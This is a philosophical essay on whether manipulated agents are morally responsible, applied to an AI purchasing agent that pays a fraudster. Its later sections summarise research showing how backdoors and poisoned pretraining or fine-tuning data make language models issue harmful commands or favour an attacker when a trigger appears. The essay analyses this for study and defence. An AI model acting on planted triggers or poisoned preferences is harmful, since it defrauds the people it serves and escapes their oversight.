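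Sally's excuse may also be temporary. According to De Marco, bypassing accounts allow that a person can become responsible for acting on implanted attitudes once she has had a suitable opportunity to shed them, learn to resist them or integrate them with the rest of her values. How long that takes presumably depends on the person and the attitude.

### Making one's reasoning one's own

Fischer and Ravizza require more of an agent's history than the absence of manipulation. They set two conditions for responsibility, moderate responsiveness to reasons and ownership. Both apply to the "mechanism" behind an act, which is the process that actually produces it, such as ordinary deliberation.

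Moderate responsiveness has two parts. First, an agent using the mechanism must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a regular and understandable pattern. Second, there must be at least one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and, using the same mechanism, does otherwise for that reason. The second requirement is deliberately weak, so that people who see what they ought to do but often fail to do it remain responsible.

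Agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which in this theory means forming certain beliefs about themselves. They must see that their choices have effects in the world. They must also regard themselves as fair targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude when they act from that mechanism. Finally, both beliefs must be based in an appropriate way on their evidence. A child who breaks a toy and sees a friend's anger is gathering evidence for these beliefs. Someone given the same beliefs overnight by a surgeon would hold them without that evidence.

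Fischer and Ravizza offer two kinds of example to show that history matters. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian may be responsible because of the earlier decision to drink, and people who act under hypnosis or brainwashing seem not to be responsible. Mele thinks neither kind supports a historical requirement as strong as theirs. The driver's responsibility is indirect, since it comes from his decision to drink. The hypnosis and brainwashing examples suggest that some histories excuse an agent, but it does not follow that an agent must have a history to be responsible.

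Mele tests the requirement about evidence with the example of Phil, who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody is a fair target of praise or blame. Phil is kind and often spends his Saturdays building houses for a charity. One night, brain surgery gives him the belief that he does deserve praise and blame, though nothing in his experience led him to it. The next day he builds as usual and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would deny him that credit. His belief has the wrong origin, but he would have helped build the houses anyway. If readers excuse Sally and credit Phil, the reversal of her values probably matters more than a lack of evidence for beliefs about oneself.

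Pereboom objects instead that manipulators could cause someone to satisfy the conditions for ownership, a possibility Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge. He thinks readers would still excuse that person. If they would, ownership does not distinguish manipulated agents from ordinary ones.

McKenna's history-sensitive theory is more modest. He had long defended structural accounts against Mele's examples while remaining officially undecided, and he aims to keep only what is most convincing in those examples. When unsheddable values help to cause an act, he requires that the agent had the opportunity to assess, endorse and sustain those values without interference that bypassed its ability to do so. If the agent could have shed the values behind the act, their origin does not affect its responsibility.

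McKenna's condition requires only an opportunity to assess one's values. Mele's stories usually include more than that; Chuck, for example, worked at becoming cruel. Many people never examine the values they grew up with, but that alone does not excuse them under McKenna's condition. Among people with ordinary pasts, it mainly excuses those whose manipulators took the opportunity away. Beth had thought carefully about her old values, but she had no chance to assess Ann's values before they governed her life.

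### A child's first values

Everyone acquires their first values, often from parents and teachers, long before they can assess them. If every value acquired this way excused the acts that came from it, it would be hard to see how anyone ever became responsible.

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers deal with this by dividing moral development into two stages. In early childhood, a child's first values are authentic if they include whatever the child needs to become a responsible agent, and if neither the values nor the way adults instilled them will prevent this later. Teaching a child to care about other people's pain passes this test, while terrifying a child into unquestioning obedience probably fails it. In the later stage, a change in values must go through the person's own capacity to evaluate it. Haji summarises his view as being that responsibility does not require a past, but an agent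 with a past must have one "of a certain sort".

In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, McKenna (2021) doubts that the origin of a child's first values matters. The child has no control over these values, whether they come from parents or manipulators, so they are a matter of luck. He suggests that only their content matters, since some values are so objectionable that they damage the child's ability to act morally. He limits this suggestion to young children and calls it "Little Agent Internalism".

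Mele replies with a story about Mickey, a nice boy who is about to perform the first act for which he could be responsible. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Blaming him seems unfair. Before the manipulation, Mickey did not yet have the control that responsibility requires, but he had learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted some of his behaviour. The manipulators replaced values that he had helped to form, and without their interference he would probably not have been unkind.

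This verdict is plausible, but it does not follow from Mele's four conditions, because Mickey has no long-standing values for which he is responsible. Mele accepts this. He designed the conditions for adults like Sally, for whom he thinks the case against structural accounts is strongest, and he has no general theory of how children become responsible. Haji and Cuypers offer one, but it requires predicting how a set of values will affect a child's later development.

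### The structural reply

Frankfurt rejects all these requirements. He holds that people are responsible for what they do if they want to do it and wholeheartedly endorse that desire. He adds that their desires and attitudes must be fairly well integrated into the rest of their psychology, since otherwise those desires and attitudes would not really be their own. If a person meets these conditions, "it really does not matter how he got that way", as Mele quotes him. Beth endorses her new working life as fully as Ann endorses hers, so on Frankfurt's view she is equally responsible for it. Sally examined her desire to kill George and found no conflict with her other values, so Frankfurt would have to blame her for the murder.

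Some structural theorists can explain why a terrible past often seems to excuse wrongdoing. In a story by Susan Wolf, a ruthless dictator raises his son JoJo to share his values. Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible for his cruelty, because he cannot tell right from wrong. On this view, his upbringing matters only because it caused that inability, and anyone with the same inability would have the same excuse, whatever the cause. This explanation is harder to apply to Sally if, as Mele intends, she is just as able as Chuck to recognise and respond to reasons.

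Defenders of structural accounts also point to changes in ordinary life. De Marco and Cyr mention new parents and religious converts who report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled. We don't usually excuse them for what they do afterwards. A supporter of Mele can answer that these people did not lose all their old values overnight, and a supporter of McKenna can add that most of them have time to question the new ones. Both answers are weaker for a very sudden conversion, where the convert may differ from Sally only in that no psychologists were involved.

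Suppose that the psychologists instead give Chuck Sally's old values, and he spends the next day on charitable work that he would never have considered before. Many readers will feel that he deserves no credit. Some philosophers explain Sally's innocence by her inability to act well for good reasons. Chuck now has that ability, so their explanation implies that he does deserve credit. An account based on the reversal of values implies that neither Sally nor Chuck is responsible.

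McKenna questions how much weight we should give such reactions. People who do not share Mele's reaction to his stories may have a different conception of responsibility, so more stories of the same kind may not persuade them. In *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency*, Vargas holds that history matters in some cases, but in fewer than we might think. He expects a good theory of responsibility to depart from common sense in places, which would allow it to reject some of these reactions.

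### Agents with no past

David Zimmerman calls agents that come into existence fully formed "instant agents". Such an agent would have no past that could have gone right or wrong. This is a particular problem for Fischer and Ravizza, because an instant agent cannot have learned from the results of earlier acts.

Mele's example is Athena, who appears by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values. She can drop any value the moment she wants to, so none of them is compelled. Mele argues that if Athena is possible, she could be responsible for the first thing she does, so no account that requires a history of earlier action can be correct. His own four conditions are consistent with this, because nobody has reversed values that Athena held for years.

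An agent like Athena may not be possible. Donald Davidson argued that thoughts get their content partly from a thinker's past interactions with the world. He imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself that forms by accident, and denied that it would have any thoughts. If he was right, Athena could not act in her first moment. Mele tries to avoid this difficulty with "minutelings". Technicians grow a human body that has never been conscious and give it a copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories. The being then wakes and lives for at most a minute. Its beliefs and values come from that person, which gives them a suitable causal source, so it can think and decide. But someone might say that the being is that person in a second place, in which case it has a past.

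Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for its one decision, and he suggests why many readers may be equally unsure. If children ever become responsible, then people can be responsible for an act without being responsible for any part of the state of mind that produced it, since a child's first responsible act comes from a state of mind like that. It may still be true that nobody is *fully* responsible for such an act. A child's first responsible act is usually something small, like helping a playmate find his shoes. In stories about instant agents, the first act tends to be an adult crime such as murder, and we have no practice in judging such cases.

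McKenna compares two women who do the same thing for the same reasons. A god creates Suzie Instant as an adult, with false memories and values she cannot shed. Suzie Normal has the same psychology but acquired it by living an ordinary life. Suzie Instant is wrong about her whole past, which might excuse some of her acts, so the example needs an act that does not depend on those mistakes. A structural theorist concludes that the two women are equally responsible.

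On McKenna's modest theory they differ, because only Suzie Normal had the opportunity to question her values. Someone might object that the opportunity made no difference, since in a deterministic universe she was always going to end up with the same values. McKenna replies that compatibilists cannot use this objection, because they already believe that an inevitable act can deserve praise or blame. The reply is fair to compatibilists, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who believes that inevitability excuses.

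### Is it the route or the manipulator?

Philosophers who think Sally's past excuses her disagree about which part of it does. Bypassing theorists, including Mele, Haji and Cuypers, point to how she acquired her new values. Others defend manipulator-focused views, on which she is less responsible, or not responsible, because she was subject to another agent's will. Both explanations lead to the same answer for Sally, so philosophers test them on cases where only one applies.

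One such case replaces the psychologists with a natural event. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her values in the same way. She wakes, deliberates and kills her neighbour. If Natalie has an excuse, the reason cannot be another agent's intentions. She would also lose responsibility without it transferring to anyone else, since a storm cannot be blamed.

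Xiaofei Liu defends manipulator-focused views with a case called Machine Induction. Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that no agent designed or controls. The signals shape his character and values and prompt particular thoughts. By chance, he comes to think like an ordinary person and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. He plans and carries out the murder of White. Liu argues that this Plum does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, so a compatibilist should hold him responsible.

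According to Liu, the case also puts bypassing theorists in a dilemma. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic universe and give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the signals, which is the hard-line position they wanted to avoid.

De Marco answers that the dilemma depends on leaving the effect of the signals vague. If a single burst reverses Plum's values as drastically as the psychologists reversed Sally's, a bypassing theorist can excuse him without excusing everyone, because most people in a deterministic universe never undergo such a reversal. If instead the signals affect him no more than a friend's provoking remark would, Plum is responsible, and he would still be responsible if a manipulator had sent them. De Marco suggests that accepting this conclusion is hardly taking a hard line.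 Between these extremes, responsibility may come in degrees, with larger changes excusing more.

De Marco reaches this answer by first simplifying the story so that the signals affect Plum only once, whereas Liu's Plum lives among them from childhood. De Marco thinks Mele's conditions would still excuse Plum if his values were drastically reversed again and again throughout his life. But those conditions mention values that a person has held for years, and this Plum may have none. A lifetime of tiny nudges is an even harder case. De Marco is unsure what readers will think of a case where a manipulator sends every nudge with the murder in mind. He notes that marketing already works on people in a similar way.

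Manipulator-focused theorists have tried to explain what is special about another agent's involvement. Gideon Yaffe argues that manipulators keep their victims developing as intended. A captor who keeps a man in a dark room from childhood to make him docile would correct him if he began to develop differently, whereas a man who became docile through bad luck could have developed another way. Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame for an act if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless the person intentionally caused the other to have that intention. Marcela Herdova argues that the victim has become the manipulator's tool.

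Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offer a causal test, on which the source of an act is the earlier factor that most reliably predicts it across changes in that factor and in the surrounding circumstances. For Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote, that factor is Diana's decision. Suppose that, just before he acted, Ernie had received a message that his sister had landed on Mars, and had forgotten what he was about to do. His own decision would not have produced the act. But Diana would have foreseen the message and designed the zygote differently, so that he would still perform the act.

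De Marco and Cyr test these proposals by changing the manipulator and leaving the victim's experience much as it was:

- The psychologists die as soon as they have altered Sally. They can no longer correct her course, but she seems no more to blame for killing George.
- A second neighbour, Henry, sees Sally disposing of the body, so she kills him too. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw his death. On Waller's view, her excuse covers George and not Henry.
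- A beginner performs his first operation and turns a kind woman into a murderer by luck. His later patients mostly die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. His decision was a poor predictor of what the woman would do, so Deery and Nahmias's test locates the source of the murder in her.
- A manipulator named Mac is driving with a machine that alters values. His truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal changes a woman named Claudia on a passing bus. Whether she has an excuse on Deery and Nahmias's view may depend on whether Mac had already planned to alter her later.

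The last result is especially odd, since the same accident changes Claudia in the same way whether or not she was on Mac's list. Waller's view handles the lucky beginner better, because the beginner did intend the murder. But it also implies that anyone who eats a chocolate bar at a friend's suggestion is less to blame for eating it, and it cannot explain why Ernie seems to have a much better excuse than the person who eats the chocolate.

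A well-known example of Frankfurt's also raises a problem for Yaffe's emphasis on the manipulator's readiness to intervene. A neuroscientist secretly monitors a man and will make him choose a certain way if he is not about to choose that way himself. The man makes that choice unaided, and the neuroscientist does nothing. Many philosophers hold the man responsible although he could not have chosen otherwise. Someone's readiness to interfere therefore does not seem to be enough to excuse an agent, and a manipulator-focused theorist has to add that the manipulator actually interfered.

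Bypassing theorists can explain all of these cases, because in each the excuse depends on what happened to the victim. But they cannot explain why Ernie would be less responsible than a man who grew from an ordinary zygote, since Diana finished her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass. This is a serious gap for anyone who does not share Fischer's view that Ernie is responsible, and De Marco and Cyr suspect that it explains why most recent proposals focus on the manipulator. They conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive result. Still, bypassing is the stronger explanation when the manipulated agent already has values of its own, because it does not make Sally's excuse depend on facts about the psychologists that make no difference to her.

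These disagreements affect what an investigator would need to find out about an agent that has done harm.

| Account | Question about the past | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Mele | Did recent manipulation, without the agent's consent, reverse long-held values and make the act attractive? | What the agent valued before and after the change, who or what caused it, and whether the older values still had any influence |
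| Fischer and Ravizza | Did the agent come to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame on the basis of evidence? | The agent's beliefs about itself and the experiences that led to them |
| McKenna | If the agent could not shed the values behind the act, did it ever have an opportunity to assess them free of bypassing? | How fixed the values were, and what chances the agent had to question them |
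| Haji and Cuypers | Did the agent's first values prepare it to become responsible, and did later changes go through its own judgement? | How others instilled the first values, what those values led to, and how the agent acquired later ones |
| Frankfurt (structural) | None | Whether the agent now stands wholeheartedly behind its desire, and whether the desire fits its other attitudes |
| Manipulator-focused views | Did another agent intervene to bring about the act? | Who intervened, what they intended, and how closely the act depended on their plan |

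## Is every trained AI system already a manipulated agent?

Unlike Beth, who had values of her own before the brainwashers changed them, an AI model has no values before training. If the purchasing agent cares about anything, it does so because other people trained it for their own purposes, and it never had a chance to object. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that this history is enough to stop any robot from being morally responsible. If they are right, a fraudster who tampers with an AI agent doesn't take any responsibility away from it, because it never had any.

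### A robot with every capacity

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually pick a capacity, such as consciousness or moral feeling, and argue that responsibility requires it and robots lack it. Engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting the robot everything. Their imagined robot is conscious and has emotions. It foresees what its actions will lead to, reflects critically on its values and adopts those that it thinks reasons support best. They argue that it may still not be responsible, in roughly these steps:

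1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a value that it cannot shed and did not arrange to have.
3. Engineers give a robot its basic goals, and the robot cannot shed them.
4. Therefore, a robot is not responsible for actions that are rooted in those goals.

"Autonomous" here means governing oneself by one's own values. Engineers use the word for any machine that can sense, learn and act without a human operator, which is a much lower standard. The second step is Mele's condition about compelled attitudes.

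One objection to the third step is that robots learn, sometimes in ways that surprise their designers. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that a robot needs a goal before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for example, a reward function scores the results of a system's actions, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Without an objective of this kind, the robot would have no motivation to act or learn. They therefore count the reward function as one of the robot's own attitudes. It guides everything the robot learns later, and the robot seems unable to get rid of it.

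This fits a robot that keeps learning from the same reward function while it works, but it fits the purchasing agent less well. A language model's reward function is part of the program that trains the model, and that program has usually finished running before the agent reads an invoice. Training leaves the model with dispositions, which may differ from what the function was meant to reward. But Hakli and Mäkelä could revise the third step to say that training gives the model dispositions it did not arrange and cannot remove on its own. This is true of most deployed models, which cannot alter their own parameters during a task.

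*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) applies the conclusion to robots in general, not only to those that exist today. It adds that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. On this view, the purchasing agent could not share any of the blame with the manager who gave it the task.

### Don't genes and upbringing program people too?

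People also owe their characters to influences they did not choose. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this but reply that the kind of influence matters. They argue that a robot's character necessarily comes from something like manipulation, while a human's usually does not.

Hakli and Mäkelä describe a man who adopts the values of his father, a tyrannical soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uncomfortable and begins to question his aims. He goes through a crisis, gives up nearly all his old values and becomes a peace activist. This is believable about a man, but they ask whether we could even imagine it about a robot.

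The comparison is uneven because it sets the mercenary's learned values against the robot's basic goals. The mercenary did not replace everything. His discomfort at bloodshed led him to question the rest, and he probably did not choose to be capable of that discomfort. Similarly, people dislike pain and want company from infancy, before they have any control over their mental lives, and they cannot simply shed these attitudes as adults. By the standard in the second step, people do not act autonomously when they act on these attitudes. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot reply that nobody engineered them, because they follow Mele in holding that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. They must either give up that claim or accept that their argument threatens human responsibility too.

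The robot equivalent of the mercenary would have some fixed basic goals and many learned values that it could question. Hakli and Mäkelä's own robot seems to be like this, since they allow it to adopt the values that reasons support best. It could presumably also drop values that reasons do not support.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system without sentience could have rational autonomy, which is roughly the ability to decide for oneself what to value and how to live. According to the paper, a language model that can write any intelligible document must have had a great deal of training, which presumably inclined it towards some values. But a standard of autonomy that ruled out such inclinations would be too demanding for humans as well.

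### Design as covert manipulation

A stronger version of the argument treats design itself as covert manipulation. The philosopher Robert Kane uses the term "covert nonconstraining control" for cases in which people do exactly what they want, but only because someone else has secretly arranged what they want. According to the argument, design has the same effect on a machine. People build machines for a purpose and need some assurance that the machine will achieve it, so the design must settle what the machine aims at, how it chooses, and which options it has.

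Restricting someone's options need not excuse them. Suppose Xavier secretly ensures that everything Yusuf can do will hurt Zoe. If Yusuf wants to hurt her anyway, he can still be to blame. But if Xavier alters Yusuf's mind so that Yusuf cannot conceive of doing anything except hurting her, Yusuf seems not responsible. On this argument, a designer does to a machine what Xavier does to Yusuf in the second case.

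Adding a random element would not free the machine, because the design determines which options the random element selects from and makes the machine follow the result. Letting the machine rewrite its own program would not free it either, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. But this argument about rewriting is too broad, because it would also imply that people who revise their values are not free. They too judge the changes by values they already have, and those go back to values they did not choose.

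Companies are a harder case for the argument, since founders design a company for a purpose and we still hold the company responsible. A defender can answer that a company is made up of people whose wills the founders did not design and who can change its policies. A machine's developers and users can also change it, but they are not parts of it.

Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, explain the company's responsibility differently. They imagine a company whose founders set it up to make a profit from phones. It could avoid conflict minerals in one or two products, but not in all of them without losing its profit. Its contracts and investments prevent it from changing its purpose any time soon. Collins and de Haan still think the company is responsible when it buys the minerals and helps to fund violence. They argue that manipulation of an agent's goals or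 procedures excuses an act only if the imposed features determined how the agent performed it. The founders imposed the goal of profit but let the company decide how to pursue it.

This principle is meant to cover every kind of agent, so it should also apply to an AI agent that has real discretion in its work. But the example is less convincing for machines than for companies, because the company deliberates through people, whom nobody designed.

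The argument from design also has to allow for weak design. Suppose engineers give a robot only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn from happy people how to do this. Their purpose determines so little of what the robot does that it might be free enough to be responsible. It is unclear how weak the design would have to be.

This exception could matter a great deal for language models. Their developers choose training material and ways of scoring answers, rather than writing each value in code, and then test a model whose behaviour they could not fully predict. But some later training aims at very specific conduct, such as refusing certain requests. The purchasing agent might therefore be weakly designed in its general outlook but strongly designed in how it handles bank details.

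### What a designer would have to do

The closest human parallel to a designed AI agent is Ernie, whose zygote the goddess Diana designed. The standard replies to his case all seem to allow that a designed agent can be responsible, but they would imply very different requirements for its designer.

Hard-liners and structural theorists don't make responsibility depend on an agent's past. On their view, if Ernie is responsible because he reasons well and endorses his desires, so is an AI agent with the same make-up. The designer has to build the right capacities, which may be very difficult, but can choose any values compatible with them. Even an agent designed to be a willing thief would be to blame for stealing.

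History-sensitive accounts require more. Haji and Cuypers's test would limit the designer's choice of first values. If the agent has values it cannot shed, McKenna's would require that it get a chance to assess them before acting on them. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement takes longest to meet, because the designer cannot simply install the agent's beliefs about itself. The agent would need time to form them by acting and seeing how others respond. Mele's four-part excuse does not apply to a newly made agent, although his earlier condition about compelled attitudes might still be a problem.

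On Waller's manipulator-focused view, an agent could be fully to blame only for acts that its designer did not set out to bring about.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) turns Deery and Nahmias's causal test, which looks for the best predictor of an act, into a condition on design. An agent is autonomous in an action only if the "causal source" the test identifies is not another agent's action. Evolution can be a causal source without undermining autonomy, because it is not an agent. Gudmunsen concludes that Hakli and Mäkelä are wrong about design in general but right about most actual designs. Designers could avoid the problem by letting chance or an evolutionary process shape the agent, and Gudmunsen considers evolution more achievable.

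But designers who use evolution still choose the environment in which candidate systems compete, and often the test that decides which ones survive. If that test reliably produces a certain behaviour from many different starting points, the choice of test may predict the behaviour better than anything else, and the designers' choice would again be the causal source. To avoid this, they would have to leave the outcome so open that they could not count on the agent to do any particular job, such as paying a company's invoices, and it would then be of little use to a company that needed that job done.

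### What separates training from tampering?

If ordinary training excuses the purchasing agent, the fraudster's tampering adds no excuse. A clean model that carelessly paid a forged invoice would be as blameless as a poisoned one. If ordinary training does not excuse the agent, anyone who says that tampering does must explain the difference. The technique cannot be the difference, because in version B the fraudster's documents went through the same training process as the developer's other material.

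One possible difference is that the fraudster depends on secrecy, while a developer can publish the standards it trains a model to follow. But the training may still be hidden from the model. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose beliefs and goals a company called OpenMind controls without her knowledge. When she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief, which the paper calls wrongful brainwashing. This treatment might wrong Emma without excusing what she does later, just as someone with a cruel upbringing can still be to blame for cheating a friend.

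A developer could tell a model how it came to have its values, but this would help the model only if it could use the information to resist or change them. Suppose the psychologists who altered Sally had left her a note explaining what they did. She would read it with her new values and might still find killing George attractive.

Offering reasons does not by itself distinguish legitimate training from manipulation, because the presence of reasons in the training material does not show that the agent assessed them. Parents often explain their rules, and a developer can include explanations in the training material. But training on a text makes the model better at predicting that text, whether or not the model would judge its arguments to be good. The fraudster can also fill his planted documents with arguments for choosing his company.

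The stage of training may matter more. At the beginning, a model, like a very young child, has no capacity to assess values, so training cannot bypass that capacity. By the time a developer fine-tunes the model, it may have some capacity to assess values, and the new training could change its values without engaging it. On Haji and Cuypers's account, this late change is harder to defend than the early training. It also looks more like what happened to Beth, even when the developer makes the change. An attacker who plants documents in pretraining data, however, helps to form the model's first values. Whether training forms values or overrides them therefore does not depend on whether a developer or an attacker is responsible for it.

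The developer and the fraudster also have different aims, since the developer wants a useful product and the fraudster wants the firm's money. This affects how we should judge each of them, but it does not change how much control the agent has. An activist might plant a backdoor that makes the agent refuse to pay a supplier that uses forced labour. The activist's motives are better than the fraudster's, but the agent has no more control. Besides, ordinary training is not mainly for the agent's benefit, even if the agent has interests of its own. Permission does not affect control either. If the law had allowed the dean to have Beth brainwashed, she would have had no more control over her new values.

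A more promising difference is whether the agent can later reconsider what others have given it. This would explain why openness and reasons seem important, since both are useful to an agent that can revise its values. It also fits McKenna's condition. The contrast is clearest between a rule the agent knows about and can question and a hidden response the agent never reviews.

Ordinary training does not clearly pass this test either. An agent may reason its way to a new conclusion during a task, but unless it keeps notes or someone retrains it, it usually starts the next task with the same dispositions. Developers have good reason to limit how far an agent can revise its dispositions, because if it can argue itself out of a rule against accepting unverified bank details, a fraudster may be able to argue it out of the rule too.

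The difference between training and tampering is probably one of degree, and it varies by disposition. A general tendency to be helpful leaves an agent much to decide, but a trained reflex to refuse a certain request leaves it very little, as does a planted reflex to pay when a certain phrase appears. If an agent is excused because it could not question a disposition and had no discretion in acting on it, the excuse will sometimes apply to behavior its developer trained.

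### Are current models responsible agents at all?

Hakli and Mäkelä grant the capacities needed for responsibility only for the sake of argument, and others deny that current models have them. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that only an agent that can make commitments can be responsible. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands it as her own commitment and can recognise that she has failed to keep it. She can do this only if her mental states mean something to her. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

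Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. At each step, a model computes probabilities for possible next tokens and a sampling procedure selects one, so the same prompt can produce different answers without the model choosing between them. A model may also argue in one conversation that people should keep promises and in another that breaking them is justified, without treating either conclusion as binding.

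That last point is useful because researchers can test how consistently a model keeps to a position. The argument from sampling is weaker. A system that computes probabilities might also respond to reasons, just as people respond to reasons even though their individual brain cells do not. If changing the moral reasons in a situation changes an agent's behaviour in a regular and understandable way, that is at least some evidence of the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles. Keshet replies that having the right organisation does not by itself make a system's states meaningful to it, but functionalists deny this, so the reply needs further support.

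In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) accepts that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent, even without consciousness. Semler distinguishes agents that can act wrongly without being responsible from full moral agents, which can also be responsible, and argues that existing systems were neither. They lacked moral understanding, responsiveness to moral reasons, and the mental states needed for intentional action. The thesis dates from January 2025, so later systems might overcome these objections, but success at longer and harder tasks would not establish that they have moral understanding.

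Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) make the most developed functionalist case for blaming AI systems in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane, realises that stopping would delay him and that nobody would find out, and runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same single goal, and it does the same thing for the same reason. The philosophers argue that both are blameworthy in a limited sense, which they call attributability. Each driver's action expresses something morally bad about the driver, so it is fitting to judge the driver negatively and to disapprove. This does not imply that either deserves punishment.

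They rely on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which an agent is blameworthy if its behaviour is explained by a desire for something wrong or the lack of a desire for something right. On several accounts of desire, a machine can have desires. On Schroeder's account, wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. For example, when Louis makes the right dance step, his partner smiles, and he becomes more likely to repeat the step. His learning system treats the smile as a reward, so he wants people to smile at him. Reinforcement learning can work in a similar way. Hakli and Mäkelä think the reward function prevents a robot from being responsible, but on this theory it helps to give the robot desires for which we can blame it.

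Dogs and toddlers also lack a desire to avoid killing people, and we do not blame them. Altehenger and colleagues answer that the lack of a desire explains an act only if the agent could quite easily have had that desire. A dog's biology rules this out, but a programmer could have given Tesber the desire, or Tesber could have learned it. This answer is awkward because how easily engineers could have built Tesber differently seems more relevant to blaming the engineers than to blaming Tesber.

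Altehenger and colleagues' reply to Hakli and Mäkelä is stronger. Travis may be ruthless because he had a bad childhood, or because evil neuroscientists manipulated him. Either cause might make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. Likewise, Tesber's programming does not change the character that its behaviour expresses. They do not claim that AI systems deserve harmful blame, the kind that mainly concerns Pereboom and Mele.

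If this limited kind of blame does not depend on where a desire came from, however, it does not matter whether the developer or a fraudster put it there. In version B, we could disapprove of the agent's favouritism towards the fraudster's company just as we could if the developer had trained the agent to favour that company. Manipulation would matter only to a more demanding kind of blame, on which the agent might deserve resentment or a penalty, and it is much less certain that an AI model can be responsible in that sense.

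The question of whether an attack excuses an AI agent therefore arises only if the agent has the capacities that the more demanding kind of responsibility requires and its ordinary training has not already excused it.

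## Is an AI agent responsible for what a backdoor or poisoned training data makes it do?

Suppose the purchasing agent has every capacity that full responsibility requires, and its ordinary training has not already excused it. In version A, it pays €40,000 because a phrase in an invoice triggers a backdoor. In version B, planted documents have given it a lasting preference for the fraudster's company. Whether the agent has an excuse in either version depends partly on which account of responsibility is right and partly on facts about AI models, some of which researchers have started to measure.

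### What planted data does to a model

An attacker can create a backdoor with very little poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

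Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and these models did not go through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to version A. The researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text of three small models so that a trigger would make them issue a harmful command. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. Each agent had 32 attempts at each request. When the trigger was ordinary text, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the harmful command at least once for 92.7 per cent of requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5 per cent. Without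 a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

The effect of planted training data can depend on the other data mixed with it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests that did not mention Michael, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Their explanation is that the planted lists alone don't show whether the odd behaviour goes with the name or with the task, and that clean examples of the same task, without the name,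 tie the behaviour to the name.

Adding harmless data to harmful training data can also turn a general tendency to misbehave into something like a backdoor. Earlier research had found that models fine-tuned only on insecure code misbehave on many unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of such code and four times as much harmless conversation. The model gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were bad when the prompt asked for a format that resembled code.

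The fraudster therefore may not control whether his documents produce version A, version B or nothing, because that can depend on what other data the developer combines with them.

### Did the agent have earlier values?

Mele's excuse for Sally requires that manipulators suddenly and radically changed values she had held for years. A model that its developer has already trained to be a careful assistant has comparable dispositions, such as questioning new bank details and preferring the better offer. The fraudster can bypass these by poisoning a later round of fine-tuning. Developers often save copies of a model at different stages of training, so an investigator can test for the earlier dispositions, as nobody could with Sally, by giving an earlier copy the same invoice.

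The match with Mele's conditions is not exact. The model's dispositions may be only weeks old, and the model may not be responsible for having them. Whether it is responsible for them matters less, because Mele reportedly thinks a person who met only his other conditions would still have an excuse.

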